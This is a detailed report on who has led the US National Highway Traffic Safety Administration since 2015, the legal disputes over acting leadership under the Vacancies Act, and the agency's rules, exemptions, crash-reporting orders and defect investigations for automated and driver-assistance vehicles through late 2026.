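# NHTSA's leaders from Rosekind to Morrison and their oversight of automated vehicles

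## Who has led NHTSA since 2015 and how acting leadership works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety within the US Department of Transportation. It writes and enforces the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which are binding performance rules for everything from brake hoses to airbags. It also oversees automated driving systems, meaning hardware and software that do the whole driving task at least under set conditions, and driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while a human stays responsible. The President nominates the administrator who heads the agency, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. Between Mark Rosekind's departure in January 2017 and Jonathan Morrison's confirmation in September 2025, NHTSA had a confirmed administrator for about three months. Deputies, lawyers and an executive director ran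 it the rest of the time, under rules that govern what they may sign and what title they may use.

### What NHTSA can do, and who holds the power

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards instead of approving cars before they go on sale. A company that wants to sell or operate vehicles that don't meet a standard, for example because they have no steering wheel, can ask for an exemption for a limited number of them. To change a standard, NHTSA has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and then issue a final rule, which can take years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026).

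For vehicles already on the road, the agency's Office of Defects Investigation looks for unreasonable safety risks and can press a manufacturer for a recall, but the legal duty starts with the manufacturer. Morrison told senators in written answers in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025) that a manufacturer has five days to file a defect notice once it has reason to believe that a vehicle, automated or not, poses an unreasonable risk. So a new technology can reach the road without a decision by NHTSA, provided the vehicle meets existing standards.

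Formally, most of this power belongs to the Secretary of Transportation. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Secretary "may" carry out the vehicle-safety laws through the NHTSA administrator and can give the administrator further duties. The Secretary also appoints the deputy administrator, with the President's approval and no Senate vote. Within the agency, NHTSA's *Organization and Delegation of Duties* (2016), a regulation, reserves the most important decisions for the administrator, including final safety standards, final decisions on defects and temporary exemptions. But it also lets the deputy make those decisions, or the chief counsel if both are absent, so a vacancy at the top does not by itself stop NHTSA from finishing a rule or forcing a recall.

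### The people in charge

NHTSA also had a long vacancy before 2017. It had gone a year without an administrator, with a deputy managing it, when the Senate unanimously confirmed Rosekind, a fatigue expert from the National Transportation Safety Board, on 16 December 2014, according to Automotive Fleet's *Senate Confirms New Head of NHTSA* (2014). Rosekind left at the end of the Obama administration. By April 2018 he was chief safety innovation officer at Zoox, a start-up developing autonomous vehicles (Korosec, *Trump Is Finally Filling the Top U.S. Traffic Safety Regulator Job*, 2018).

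Jack Danielson, the agency's executive director, served as acting deputy administrator for eight months before Heidi King became deputy administrator in September 2017. Jack Gillis of the Consumer Federation of America thought choosing a deputy before an administrator might mean that the department intended to "run NHTSA from the secretary's office rather than as a safety agency", according to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Appoints New Deputy Administrator, Still No Department Head*. James Owens, a Transportation Department lawyer, followed King in 2019. In December 2020, NHTSA described him on its website as the agency's leader, though it listed his title as deputy administrator.

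Steven Cliff was also deputy before the Senate confirmed him as administrator in May 2022. He soon left for the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, according to Transport Topics' *White House Withdraws NHTSA Nominee Ann Carlson*. Ann Carlson, the chief counsel, became acting administrator that September while on leave as a professor of environmental law, according to UCLA School of Law's *Ann Carlson named head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2022). Deputy Administrator Sophie Shulman took over from her in December 2023, Carrier Management (2023) reported.

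It is less clear who led NHTSA from January to September 2025, but it was very probably Peter Simshauser, without the title of acting administrator. He joined as chief counsel that January and began leading the agency's work on a federal framework for automated vehicles, according to his official biography, NHTSA's *Peter Simshauser*. From March 2020 to August 2024 he had been chief legal officer of Motional, a joint venture developing such vehicles, according to the financial disclosure in ProPublica's *Peter Simshauser*. A law-firm post on LexBlog calls him acting administrator, but releases from the Department of Transportation in April 2025 and from NHTSA later that year quoted him as chief counsel. If the deputy post was empty, as it still was on the February 2026 organization chart from NHTSA (2026), the 2016 regulation put the chief counsel next in line.

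| Leader | Period in charge | Title and route | Relevant jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Rosekind | December 2014 to January 2017 | Administrator; Senate confirmation | Before: National Transportation Safety Board. After: Zoox | Automotive Fleet; Korosec |
| Jack Danielson | January to September 2017 | Acting deputy administrator; line of succession | Executive director before and after | The Truth About Cars; NHTSA |
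| Heidi King | September 2017 to 2019 | Deputy administrator; nominee for administrator from April 2018 | Before: White House budget office, House Energy and Commerce Committee, GE | Korosec |
| James Owens | 2019 to January 2021 | Deputy administrator | Before: deputy general counsel, Department of Transportation | NHTSA |
| Steven Cliff | 2021 to 12 September 2022 | Deputy administrator, then administrator from 9 June 2022 after Senate confirmation | After: California Air Resources Board | Transport Topics |
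| Ann Carlson | September 2022 to 26 December 2023 | Acting administrator, with a break as nominee; previously chief counsel | Before: UCLA law professor. After: chief counsel again until the end of January 2024 | UCLA School of Law; Carrier Management |
| Sophie Shulman | December 2023 to January 2025 | Deputy administrator | Before: deputy chief of staff for policy, Department of Transportation | Carrier Management |
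| Peter Simshauser | January to September 2025 (probable) | Chief counsel; line of succession | Before: Motional | NHTSA; ProPublica |
| Jonathan Morrison | Since September 2025 | Administrator; Senate confirmation | Before: NHTSA chief counsel, then Apple | Senate Commerce Committee |

Cliff was NHTSA's confirmed administrator from 9 June to 12 September 2022, or 95 of the 3,163 days (3.0%) between 20 January 2017 and 18 September 2025. The law firm Foley & Lardner counts five months, starting in May, which would still be under 5%. These percentages cover only Senate-confirmed leadership and do not mean that nobody was running the agency the rest of the time.

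### How the Vacancies Act works

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, or Vacancies Act, governs who may temporarily fill a post that needs Senate confirmation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026) explains that the "first assistant" to the vacant office automatically takes over as its acting head. At NHTSA, that is the deputy administrator. Only the President can instead choose someone the Senate has already confirmed to another post, or a senior employee of the same agency. The employee must have worked there for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy, at a pay grade of GS-15 or higher. An acting administrator who qualifies has the administrator's full powers.

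The Justice Department has said since 2001 that a deputy who arrives after the top post falls vacant still counts as the "first assistant" under the Vacancies Act. *FAQs on the Vacancies Act*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, takes the same position. Several courts have recently disagreed, including the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit in 2025, on the ground that "the first assistant" means the one serving when the officer leaves. Those cases concerned other agencies, but the question matters for NHTSA because King, Owens, Cliff and Shulman all became deputy after the vacancy had begun.

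An acting official may serve for 210 days from the start of the vacancy. If the post is empty when a new President takes office, or falls empty in the next 60 days, the limit is 300 days. The limit applies to the office, so replacing one acting official with another does not restart the count. Separately, an acting official may serve for as long as a nomination is before the Senate. If the Senate rejects or returns the nomination, or the President withdraws it, a new 210-day period begins. Only the first two nominations extend acting service in this way.

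A nominee for administrator usually cannot also serve as acting administrator. In *NLRB v. SW General* (2017), a case about the acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, the Supreme Court held that this bar covers everyone who might act under the law, including officials the President picks to act. The bar does not apply to a nominee who served as first assistant for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy. First assistants whom the Senate confirmed to that job are also exempt, but this exception cannot apply at NHTSA because the Senate does not vote on the deputy.

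Once nobody can lawfully serve as acting administrator, the office counts as vacant, and any duty that belongs to the administrator alone falls to the Secretary. If someone else performs such a duty, the action has no legal force and nobody can ratify it later. The effect of this rule depends on which duties belong to the administrator alone, and courts disagree about that. Several appeals courts count only duties that the officer may not delegate, and one of them conceded that this makes the law's scope "vanishingly small". Some trial courts also include duties that the officer may delegate, as long as a statute or regulation assigns them to a single office.

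The narrow reading lets a deputy or a chief counsel run an agency for years without the acting title. Under NHTSA's regulation, if the posts of administrator and deputy are both empty, the chief counsel, and after that the executive director, serves as "Acting Deputy Administrator" and does everything except what the law reserves to the administrator personally. Danielson held that title in 2017. FindLaw's *Succession to Administrator* (2025) shows that the regulation's wording had not changed by January 2025.

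In *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), GAO accepted a similar arrangement at the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Two officials had run the agency in turn under a succession order, with authority over delegable duties only, and GAO found no breach because neither was given the title of acting administrator. The Third Circuit was stricter in its 2025 case. It held that an agency cannot use its general power to delegate to give one person all the duties of a vacant job, because that in effect makes the person the acting official. NHTSA's practice therefore has decent legal support, but a court could still disagree.

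### King's stalled nomination and the question of titles

The 300 days allowed for an acting administrator after the January 2017 inauguration ended in mid-November 2017. From then until President Trump nominated King in April 2018, nobody could lawfully hold that role. After the nomination, King herself still could not hold it, because she was the nominee and had not been deputy before Rosekind left. Automotive World called her "Acting Administrator" while her nomination was before the Senate, but legally she was a deputy running the agency.

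The Commerce Committee scheduled a vote on her nomination for 22 May 2018 but postponed it. Automotive World reported that her answers to questions on "big picture issues" had left many senators concerned. The full Senate never confirmed her.

Carrier Management reported that Shulman would serve as acting administrator after Carlson, but the time limit that ended Carlson's service applied to the office, and so to Shulman as well. A new nomination would have allowed an acting administrator again. Without one, she could lead NHTSA only as its deputy.

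The change of President in January 2025 started another 300-day period in which NHTSA could have an acting administrator. But Simshauser does not seem to have qualified, because he was not the deputy, the Senate had not confirmed him to any position, and he had not worked at NHTSA before the 2022 vacancy.

### The dispute over Carlson's authority

Carlson took over when Cliff resigned on 12 September 2022. She was not the deputy, but the President could choose her as a senior employee because she had been chief counsel since January 2021. The first 210 days would have ended around 10 April 2023. President Biden nominated her before then, on 27 March according to Republican senators, although AASHTO Journal's *White House Nominates Carlson to be NHTSA Chief* gives 13 February. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Commerce Republicans Sound Alarm On Biden Highway Safety Nominee*,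 Republicans on the committee opposed her mainly over fuel-economy standards, which NHTSA also sets. Biden withdrew the nomination on 30 May and returned her to the acting role.

Carlson gave up the acting role on 26 December 2023, 210 days after the withdrawal of her nomination. According to Carrier Management, she cited the law limiting temporary service.

By then thirteen Republican senators, led by Ted Cruz, had told Biden in a letter of 20 September 2023 that Carlson had no right to the post (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023). They argued that the Vacancies Act bars a nominee from acting unless that person was first assistant for 90 days in the year before the vacancy, and Carlson had been chief counsel instead. They cited *SW General* to show how broadly the bar applies, and argued that it still applies after a nomination is withdrawn, because otherwise a President could withdraw a nominee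 who was about to lose and install her anyway. The senators concluded that Carlson's actions, such as proposing fuel-economy standards for model years 2027 to 2032, were void and that no later administrator could ratify them.

The main question is whether the bar still applies after a nomination is withdrawn. The Congressional Research Service treats this as a real legal question and cites the senators' letter as an example. The only appeals court ruling it reports on this point supports the senators' position. In the same 2025 case, the Third Circuit held that the bar lasts for the entire vacancy. However, that case arose from the appointment of a federal prosecutor, and the court decided it after Carlson had left.

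The claim that everything Carlson did was void is weaker. On the narrow reading, the law voids only actions that nobody but the administrator could take. NHTSA's regulation lets the chief counsel exercise the administrator's reserved powers when the two posts above are empty, so Carlson could perhaps have signed much the same documents as chief counsel. This defense is harder to make for any period when a deputy was in office, because the deputy comes first in line.

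The administration kept her in place, and she still introduced herself as acting administrator when she testified to a House subcommittee on 13 December 2023 (Carlson 2023, *United States House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's Subcommittee on Highways*). Cruz and Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to stop her pay. Fox News explained that paying her was lawful because Biden had withdrawn her nomination before the Senate could reject it. Protect the Public's Trust asked the department's inspector general to investigate, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Watchdog Requests Investigation Into Key Official Driving Biden's EV Push*. A formal ruling would have to come from GAO, which issues decisions when Congress asks for them, or from a court, if someone injured by one of her actions sued. The Congressional Research Service, writing in April 2026, cites the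 senators' letter but no ruling on Carlson.

### Morrison's confirmation

President Trump nominated Morrison on 11 February 2025, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Trump Nominates NHTSA Administrator*, and the Senate confirmed him on 18 September by 51 to 47. The vote also covered 47 other nominees, according to Reuters' *US Senate confirms top auto safety official, who will oversee Tesla probes* (2025), so the tally is poor evidence of what senators thought of him.

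Morrison was NHTSA's chief counsel from 2017 to 2021. He then led legal, regulatory and policy work for Apple's Special Projects Group, according to NHTSA's *Jonathan Morrison*. Senator Maria Cantwell asked him to describe any work he had done on Apple's self-driving car project. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record, he replied that non-disclosure agreements prevented him from doing so and that he had not asked Apple to release him from them. He promised to consult NHTSA's ethics official before dealing with any matter that could affect Apple.

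Morrison was still administrator in August 2026, when FleetOwner's *NHTSA, NTSB leaders headline Drowsy Driving Forum in Washington* (2026) listed him for a panel that Rosekind would moderate. Lee White has since filled the deputy's post. If Morrison left while White was deputy, White could become acting administrator even under the courts' stricter reading. None of the deputies who ran the agency between 2017 and 2025 qualified under that reading.

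## Policy and rules on automated vehicles under each leader

NHTSA's safety standards were written for vehicles with a human driver, and none of them tests how well a car drives itself. The agency's leaders have therefore had to decide how to adapt the standards to vehicles without manual controls, and whether to require a minimum level of driving competence from automated driving systems. By late 2026, NHTSA had adapted its crash-protection standards and proposed changes to several others, but it had not proposed a binding requirement for driving competence.

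### Rosekind and the 2016 policy

In July 2016, soon after the first widely reported death in a Tesla on Autopilot, Mark Rosekind argued in a speech in San Francisco that waiting for perfect technology would mean more deaths. His agency had already shown some flexibility that February, when its chief counsel told Google that NHTSA would treat the software as the "driver" of a planned car with no steering wheel or pedals. But the braking standard called for a foot control, and the lawyers could not remove that requirement through interpretation. Google would need an exemption or a new rule, and NHTSA did not propose that rule until 2026.

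Rosekind and Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx released the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy on 20 September 2016. Its core was a 15-point safety assessment, for which NHTSA asked companies to send a letter explaining how they dealt with topics such as cybersecurity, privacy, ethical choices, crash protection, testing, and what the vehicle does when its system fails. The letters were voluntary, though NHTSA said it might later require them by rule.

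The policy also floated powers that only Congress could grant: approving automated vehicles before sale, ordering a company to stop immediately when NHTSA found an imminent hazard, and exempting far more vehicles from the standards. Approval before sale would have been a real break with self-certification, but Congress never granted it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican Questions for the Record* (2025), Jonathan Morrison told senators that developers can still deploy "without pre-approval from NHTSA". The cap on commercial exemptions remains 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

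### King and the lighter guidance of 2017 and 2018

Secretary Elaine Chao announced the replacement, *A Vision for Safety 2.0*, on 12 September 2017. Heidi King became deputy administrator that same month, so the agency must have prepared most of it while Jack Danielson was in charge. The new guidance cut the 15 topics to 12, dropping privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification. Under it, companies could choose to publish a self-assessment instead of sending NHTSA a letter, and they did not need to wait for the agency before testing. It also left out the 2016 policy's partial coverage of driver assistance and its proposed new powers.

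In his November 2019 Senate testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles*, Owens called this a "flexible, non-regulatory approach". The Department of Transportation as a whole issued the next document, *Automated Vehicles 3.0*, in October 2018. Like the 2017 guidance, which it left in place, it was not binding. It extended the approach to other forms of road transport, such as trucks and buses.

In October 2018, under King, NHTSA ordered the transport company Transdev to stop carrying schoolchildren in a driverless shuttle in Florida, because its exemption allowed it only to test and demonstrate the vehicle. King said that innovation must not come at the risk of public safety. The agency enforced the terms of the exemption, though it required nothing more of companies whose vehicles met the standards.

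On 28 May 2019, still under King, NHTSA issued an advance notice, a step that comes before a proposed rule, asking for comments on how its crash-avoidance standards hindered vehicles without drivers. The notice covered braking among other things, and the work that followed led to a proposal on brake pedals seven years later.

### Owens, Nuro and the Safety Board's objection

James Owens, testifying as acting administrator, told senators that every vehicle then on sale needed a fully attentive driver, including those with driver assistance. He said fully automated vehicles might one day save many lives, but some old standards could be "unintended and unnecessary barriers" to them. He also promised to use the agency's recall powers against unreasonable risks. He presented all this as work done under Chao's leadership.

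The day before, the National Transportation Safety Board had finished its investigation of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The Board, which cannot issue regulations, recommended that NHTSA require safety self-assessments from all companies testing automated driving on public roads, and that the agency evaluate them. Board member Jennifer Homendy said NHTSA had put technological progress ahead of saving lives.

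Owens's prepared testimony made the agency's case for the voluntary system without mentioning the recommendation. He said that most companies approached NHTSA before publishing an assessment, and that staff could give them technical feedback. He added that the defect law applied to every vehicle, whether or not a specific standard existed. His account of NHTSA's powers was fair, but it did not answer the Board's concern. The defect law lets the agency act once there is evidence of a danger, whereas the Board wanted somebody to check a company's safeguards before a test car hit anyone. A company with poor safeguards could also decline to publish an assessment.

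In June 2020 NHTSA launched AV TEST, a program through which companies and states could post information about road tests on a public website. Nine companies and eight states joined at the start. This program was also voluntary, and participants chose what to disclose.

The exemption that NHTSA granted Nuro in February 2020, the first commercial one for an automated vehicle, did have legal force. Nuro had applied in October 2018 to operate the R2, a small delivery vehicle with a top speed of 25 miles per hour and no room for people. The agency let Nuro build as many as 5,000 over two years without mirrors, a standard windshield or a fully compliant rear-view camera, subject to reporting conditions. General Motors presented a harder case. It had asked in January 2018 for permission to deploy a passenger car without a steering wheel, and it withdrew the request in 2020 before the agency made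 a decision.

In December 2020 NHTSA published another advance notice, in which it asked how it might judge whether an automated system senses, perceives, plans and controls a vehicle safely. This was the agency's first formal step towards a rule on driving competence. In comments filed in February 2021, the Safety Board criticized NHTSA for leaving driver assistance without minimum standards while it waited for more advanced automation. The Biden administration did not turn the notice into a performance standard.

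The Board continued this argument in March 2026, when it responded to two fatal crashes involving driver-assistance systems by recommending that NHTSA write safety regulations for them. The law firm Covington (2026) reported in mid-2026 that NHTSA had not yet replied.

### Cliff and the one major rule that NHTSA finished

In March 2020, under Owens, NHTSA proposed adapting its crash-protection standards to vehicles without manual controls. The standards assumed a driver's seat on the left with a steering wheel in front of it. The agency suggested treating that seat like any other front passenger seat, so that its occupant would get equivalent protection. It also proposed exempting delivery vehicles that never carry people from requirements meant to protect occupants.

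NHTSA issued the final rule two years later, in March 2022, under a Democratic administration. It was the agency's most important final rule on automated vehicles, and the administrator's post was vacant at the time. Steven Cliff was in charge as deputy administrator and took office as the confirmed administrator three months later. He said that people would need the same protection even when a machine took over the driving. The central idea survived the change of party, probably because it cut a design requirement without lowering protection.

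The rule covered only the protection of people in a crash, though some headlines suggested it went further. It did not change the standards on brakes, mirrors, lights and controls, so a company that wanted to sell a car with no pedals still needed an exemption.

### Carlson, Shulman and AV STEP

In July 2023, Ann Carlson announced a different approach, the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency and Evaluation Program (AV STEP). It would let companies operate vehicles that did not meet every standard if they accepted closer review. She presented it as a way to let the technology develop while NHTSA collected the information it needed for later rules.

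The agency took 18 months to turn the idea into a proposed rule. It published the text on 15 January 2025, when Sophie Shulman was deputy administrator and Biden had five days left in office. Joining the program would have been voluntary, with separate tracks for vehicles with a human ready to take over and for those without one. An independent assessor would have reviewed how each company managed safety and examined its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. Participants would have sent NHTSA regular data and reports of certain events, and NHTSA could have set conditions for each operation. In return, companies would have had a new route to exemptions.

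NHTSA withdrew the AV STEP proposal on 26 June 2026, before any of it took effect. Covington reports that the agency gave two reasons: few companies seemed likely to join, and safety advocates doubted that a voluntary program could be comprehensive enough. Both objections have some merit, but the withdrawal left NHTSA with guidance that was also voluntary, and without the independent assessments that AV STEP would have introduced for participating companies.

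In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the current U.S. Department of Transportation takes a harsher view of this period, complaining of "years of AV policy inaction" under Biden. That criticism overlooks the 2022 rule but is closer to the truth about AV STEP, which came too late for its designers to finish it.

### Duffy's framework, before Morrison arrived

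With no administrator in place, Secretary Sean Duffy announced NHTSA's new framework for automated vehicles in April 2025. Its three principles were to prioritize safety, remove regulatory barriers and enable commercial deployment, according to Transportation Today's *NHTSA unveils automated vehicle framework*. Duffy spoke of a race with China and of moving towards "a single national standard". He kept the Standing General Order on crash reporting but lightened its requirements. Each change planned in the framework needed separate legal action.

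In June Duffy promised faster decisions on commercial exemptions, which he said had taken years. Chief Counsel Peter Simshauser, probably the agency's leader at the time, said in the same NHTSA release that this would support vehicles "that can satisfy safety requirements". The agency also opened its exemption program for research and demonstrations, which had mainly served importers, to vehicles built in the United States. This part of the framework dated back to at least 2019, when Owens told senators that NHTSA was preparing a rule for the same purpose.

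Zoox, the Amazon company where Rosekind had gone to work, received the first exemption under the expanded program on 6 August 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *NHTSA Issues First-Ever Demonstration Exemption to American-Built Automated Vehicles* (2025). Zoox could carry passengers in vehicles without manual controls but could not charge them fares.

### Morrison's position

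Morrison said at his confirmation hearing on 16 July 2025 that NHTSA "cannot sit back and wait for problems to arise" with automated vehicles (*Testimony of Jonathan Morrison*, 2025). He called for a safety framework of "guidance and, yes, regulation". In written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, he said this meant amending the old standards and setting performance requirements for the competence of automated driving systems. Guidance would serve until those changes were made.

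Morrison was more careful when Senator Ted Budd asked him to commit to standards written specifically for automated driving, replying only that he would prioritize "the Secretary's vision" of a framework. He told Senator Ed Markey that with driver assistance, a human is driving at all times. But he added that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable misuse, for example by monitoring the driver or limiting where a system works, and that failing to do so could be a safety defect.

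NHTSA relied on voluntary guidance when Morrison was its chief counsel, but he now wants rules. In *NHTSA ADS Workshop Opening Remarks*, from November 2025, he said that neither the technology nor the agency's understanding of it was mature enough in those years, and that research since then had made it possible to start thinking about performance requirements. This is plausible, although the agency was already asking the public about such requirements in December 2020, while he was chief counsel.

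Morrison's decisions are hard to separate from Duffy's. NHTSA's March 2026 report to Congress describes Morrison's priorities as support for the Secretary's framework (NHTSA, 2026). A July release, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, states that Duffy "directed" the agency to take the steps announced that day, including the second Zoox exemption. The plan for rules on driving competence is the easiest to attribute to Morrison, since he argued for it before he took office, but the department has adopted it too.

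### The brake pedal and other old standards

On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance as other cars, and automated vehicles that keep manual controls would still need the brake controls. Covington notes that NHTSA acknowledged the standard tests whether the brakes work, but not whether the software applies them at the right moment.

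Tesla has an interest in the change because its two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. In July Morrison said of such vehicles that "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls", according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026).

Earlier in the year NHTSA had proposed similar changes for gear displays, windshield wipers and defrosters, and the tire information placard. The placard must go on the "driver's side," which these vehicles don't have. But in April NHTSA refused an industry request to change the seat-belt warning rules for vehicles with no driver's seat, saying the request was out of scope and needed more study.

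NHTSA followed with a lighting proposal on 23 October that included cyan lights for automated vehicles. Carter (2026) argues in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* that the package suits Tesla. That may well be true, but Zoox's vehicles also have no steering wheel, and lighting was already on NHTSA's rulemaking agenda in spring 2025.

### The Zoox exemption

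Zoox applied in September 2025 for permission to run its vehicles commercially, and NHTSA announced its approval on 30 July 2026. The decision took about ten months, faster than the roughly 15 months Nuro waited for a vehicle that carried no people. The exemption covers parts of eight safety standards and up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. To grant it, NHTSA had to find that the vehicle would be as safe as one that met the standards. According to Sidley, it was the second commercial exemption for an automated vehicle and the first for one that carries passengers.

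NHTSA received more than a hundred comments. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several disability groups supported Zoox, while labor unions were critical. NHTSA had promised oversight that would "evolve as Zoox's technology advances", and Reason, a libertarian magazine, feared that future standards might favor the company that came first. Changing the standards for everyone would reduce that risk, and NHTSA is revising all eight standards from which Zoox needed relief.

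Even with the federal exemption, Zoox still had to meet state requirements in Nevada and California before it could charge for rides, Smart Cities Dive reported. Most other robotaxis on American roads never needed an exemption because they are ordinary cars with steering wheels and pedals that meet federal safety standards.

On the same day, NHTSA changed its exemption regulation through an interim final rule, which binds immediately. Vehicles built before an exemption takes effect can now qualify for it, so companies can start production while they wait for a decision. The change also lets vehicles already running under a demonstration exemption move into paid service.

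### Rules for driving competence and the national strategy

Morrison wants tests of what he calls "behavioral competencies", with results clear enough for a manufacturer to know whether its vehicle passes. He aims to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). That schedule looks optimistic, since it left about two and a half years from the July interview for an advance notice, a proposed rule and a final rule. NHTSA is also funding a $5 million research consortium to help develop the standards, but the consortium's three-year term would run past the deadline.

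In June 2026 a United Nations working party approved a global technical regulation for automated driving, with American support. The regulation may help, but it will take effect in the United States only if NHTSA adopts it through rulemaking.

Duffy published the national strategy on 3 September 2026. It covers NHTSA and four other department agencies through fiscal year 2030, and replaces the policy statements issued since 2016. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) notes that the strategy creates no binding obligations. In it, the department promises more exemptions, revised standards and the competence rules, and leaves licensing and traffic law to the states. NHTSA was also preparing new guidance to succeed its 2017 version. The new guidance would cover subjects such as remote assistance and how vehicles should behave around emergency crews. Morrison had complained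 publicly in July about driverless vehicles obstructing first responders.

| Measure | Date | Legal force | Latest reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gear displays, wipers and defrosters | 16 March 2026 | Proposed rules | Not final in early September | Covington; Fischer |
| Tire placard | 1 April 2026 | Proposed rule | Not final in early September | Covington; Fischer |
| Brake controls | 26 June 2026 | Proposed rule | Not final in early September | Covington; Fischer |
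| AV STEP | 26 June 2026 | None; never passed the proposal stage | Withdrawn | Covington |
| Zoox commercial exemption | 30 July 2026 | Binding, with conditions | Granted for two years | NHTSA |
| Exemptions for vehicles already built | 30 July 2026 | Binding interim final rule | Issued | Sidley |
| National strategy | 3 September 2026 | Guidance | Published | Fischer |
| Vehicle lighting | 23 October 2026 | Proposed rule | Newly proposed in late October | Carter |
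| Driving competence | Planned | None yet | Advance notice in preparation in September | Fischer |

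## Investigations, crash reporting and recalls under each leader

NHTSA has no standard for driving competence, so it has had to deal with dangerous automated systems mainly through the defect law. Staff can open a defect investigation without waiting for a new rule or a confirmed administrator. Several of the cases against Tesla, Cruise and Waymo outlasted the leader who was in charge when they began, and some passed from a Democratic to a Republican administration.

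### From complaint to recall

The Office of Defects Investigation received 75,267 consumer complaints in 2019 and judged that 32,482 needed further review, according to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Its staff of about 90 also read manufacturers' reports of deaths, injuries and warranty claims, as well as news stories and lawsuits. They rank possible defects by how often a failure happens, how badly it could hurt someone and whether a driver would notice it in time.

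A formal case normally starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which investigators ask the manufacturer for records and technical information. If they need more testing, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis and may also ask other manufacturers for data. If the evidence points to a defect and the company has not acted, a panel of NHTSA experts can review the findings before the agency sends a letter requesting a recall. NHTSA can then formally decide that a defect exists and order a recall, and the Justice Department can sue to enforce the order. Cases rarely get that far because the manufacturer usually files a recall first.

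NHTSA uses separate processes to check whether an earlier recall fixed the problem (a recall query) and whether a company met its legal duties (an audit query). Members of the public can also petition for an investigation, and the agency must grant or deny the petition.

Under NHTSA's 2016 regulation, the associate administrator for enforcement runs investigations and makes the initial decision that a vehicle has a defect. The chief counsel reviews whether the case is legally sound, can issue subpoenas after notifying the administrator, and can settle most vehicle-safety penalties of up to $1 million. Only the administrator or a stand-in can make the final decision on a defect.

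Career staff can take a case through nearly every stage without a confirmed administrator. When NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's Cybercab in September 2026, the opening document, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), named an investigator, a reviewer and an approver, none of whom was the administrator. But the law firm Sidley notes in *Open for Business* (2025) that while career staff usually start cases, political appointees sign off on new enforcement actions. Whoever runs the agency can therefore delay a prominent case or speed it up.

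### The first Autopilot case and the driverless shuttles

NHTSA opened its first investigation of Tesla's Autopilot on 28 June 2016, after a Model S using the system hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver. The investigation eventually covered about 43,800 Model S and Model X cars. The agency closed it on 19 January 2017, the day before the new President took office, without finding a defect. It reasoned that the automatic braking systems of the time were not designed to handle crossing traffic, and that Autopilot needed an attentive driver.

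The closing report also included a statistic that Tesla often quoted, an almost 40% fall in crash rates after the company installed its steering feature. Quality Control Systems, a statistical consultancy, obtained the data through a lawsuit and reported in 2019 that mileage figures were missing for most of the cars. The 40% figure is therefore unreliable, but the decision to close the case did not rest on it alone.

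Rosekind's team finished its defect investigation of Autopilot before leaving. NHTSA did not open another until August 2021, although its crash investigators looked into individual Tesla crashes in the meantime.

In October 2018, Heidi King issued an order to Transdev over its school shuttle in Babcock Ranch, Florida. The shuttle, an EZ10 built by the French firm EasyMile, needed a permit because it did not meet US safety standards. NHTSA could therefore enforce the permit's terms without using the defect process, which would have required proof of a defect. Transdev ended the service.

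Under James Owens, NHTSA used the same power in February 2020. It suspended passenger rides on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states after a passenger in Columbus, Ohio, fell from a seat when a shuttle braked suddenly. The power lets NHTSA stop a vehicle quickly, but it doesn't apply to Teslas and most robotaxis, which need no permit.

### The Standing General Order

Before 2021 NHTSA often learned about crashes involving automation late, and how much it learned depended on the manufacturer. On 29 June 2021, while Steven Cliff led the agency as deputy, it issued the Standing General Order to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The companies had to report a serious crash within a day of learning about it if an automated driving system or driver assistance had been in use in the 30 seconds before impact. Serious crashes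 were those involving a death, a hospital-treated injury, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies also had to file monthly reports on less serious crashes involving automated driving systems.

The order was probably NHTSA's most important step on automated vehicles while Cliff was deputy. It did not require a confirmed administrator, because the chief counsel can issue such orders alone under the 2016 regulation.

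Under Ann Carlson, NHTSA amended the crash-reporting order, effective 15 May 2023 (*Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, 2023). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) said the biggest change for developers of automated driving systems was a new five-day deadline for reporting some crashes involving these systems. It also reported that NHTSA had used the crash data to encourage several voluntary recalls. Companies disputed whether recall rules applied to prototypes that only the manufacturer drove.

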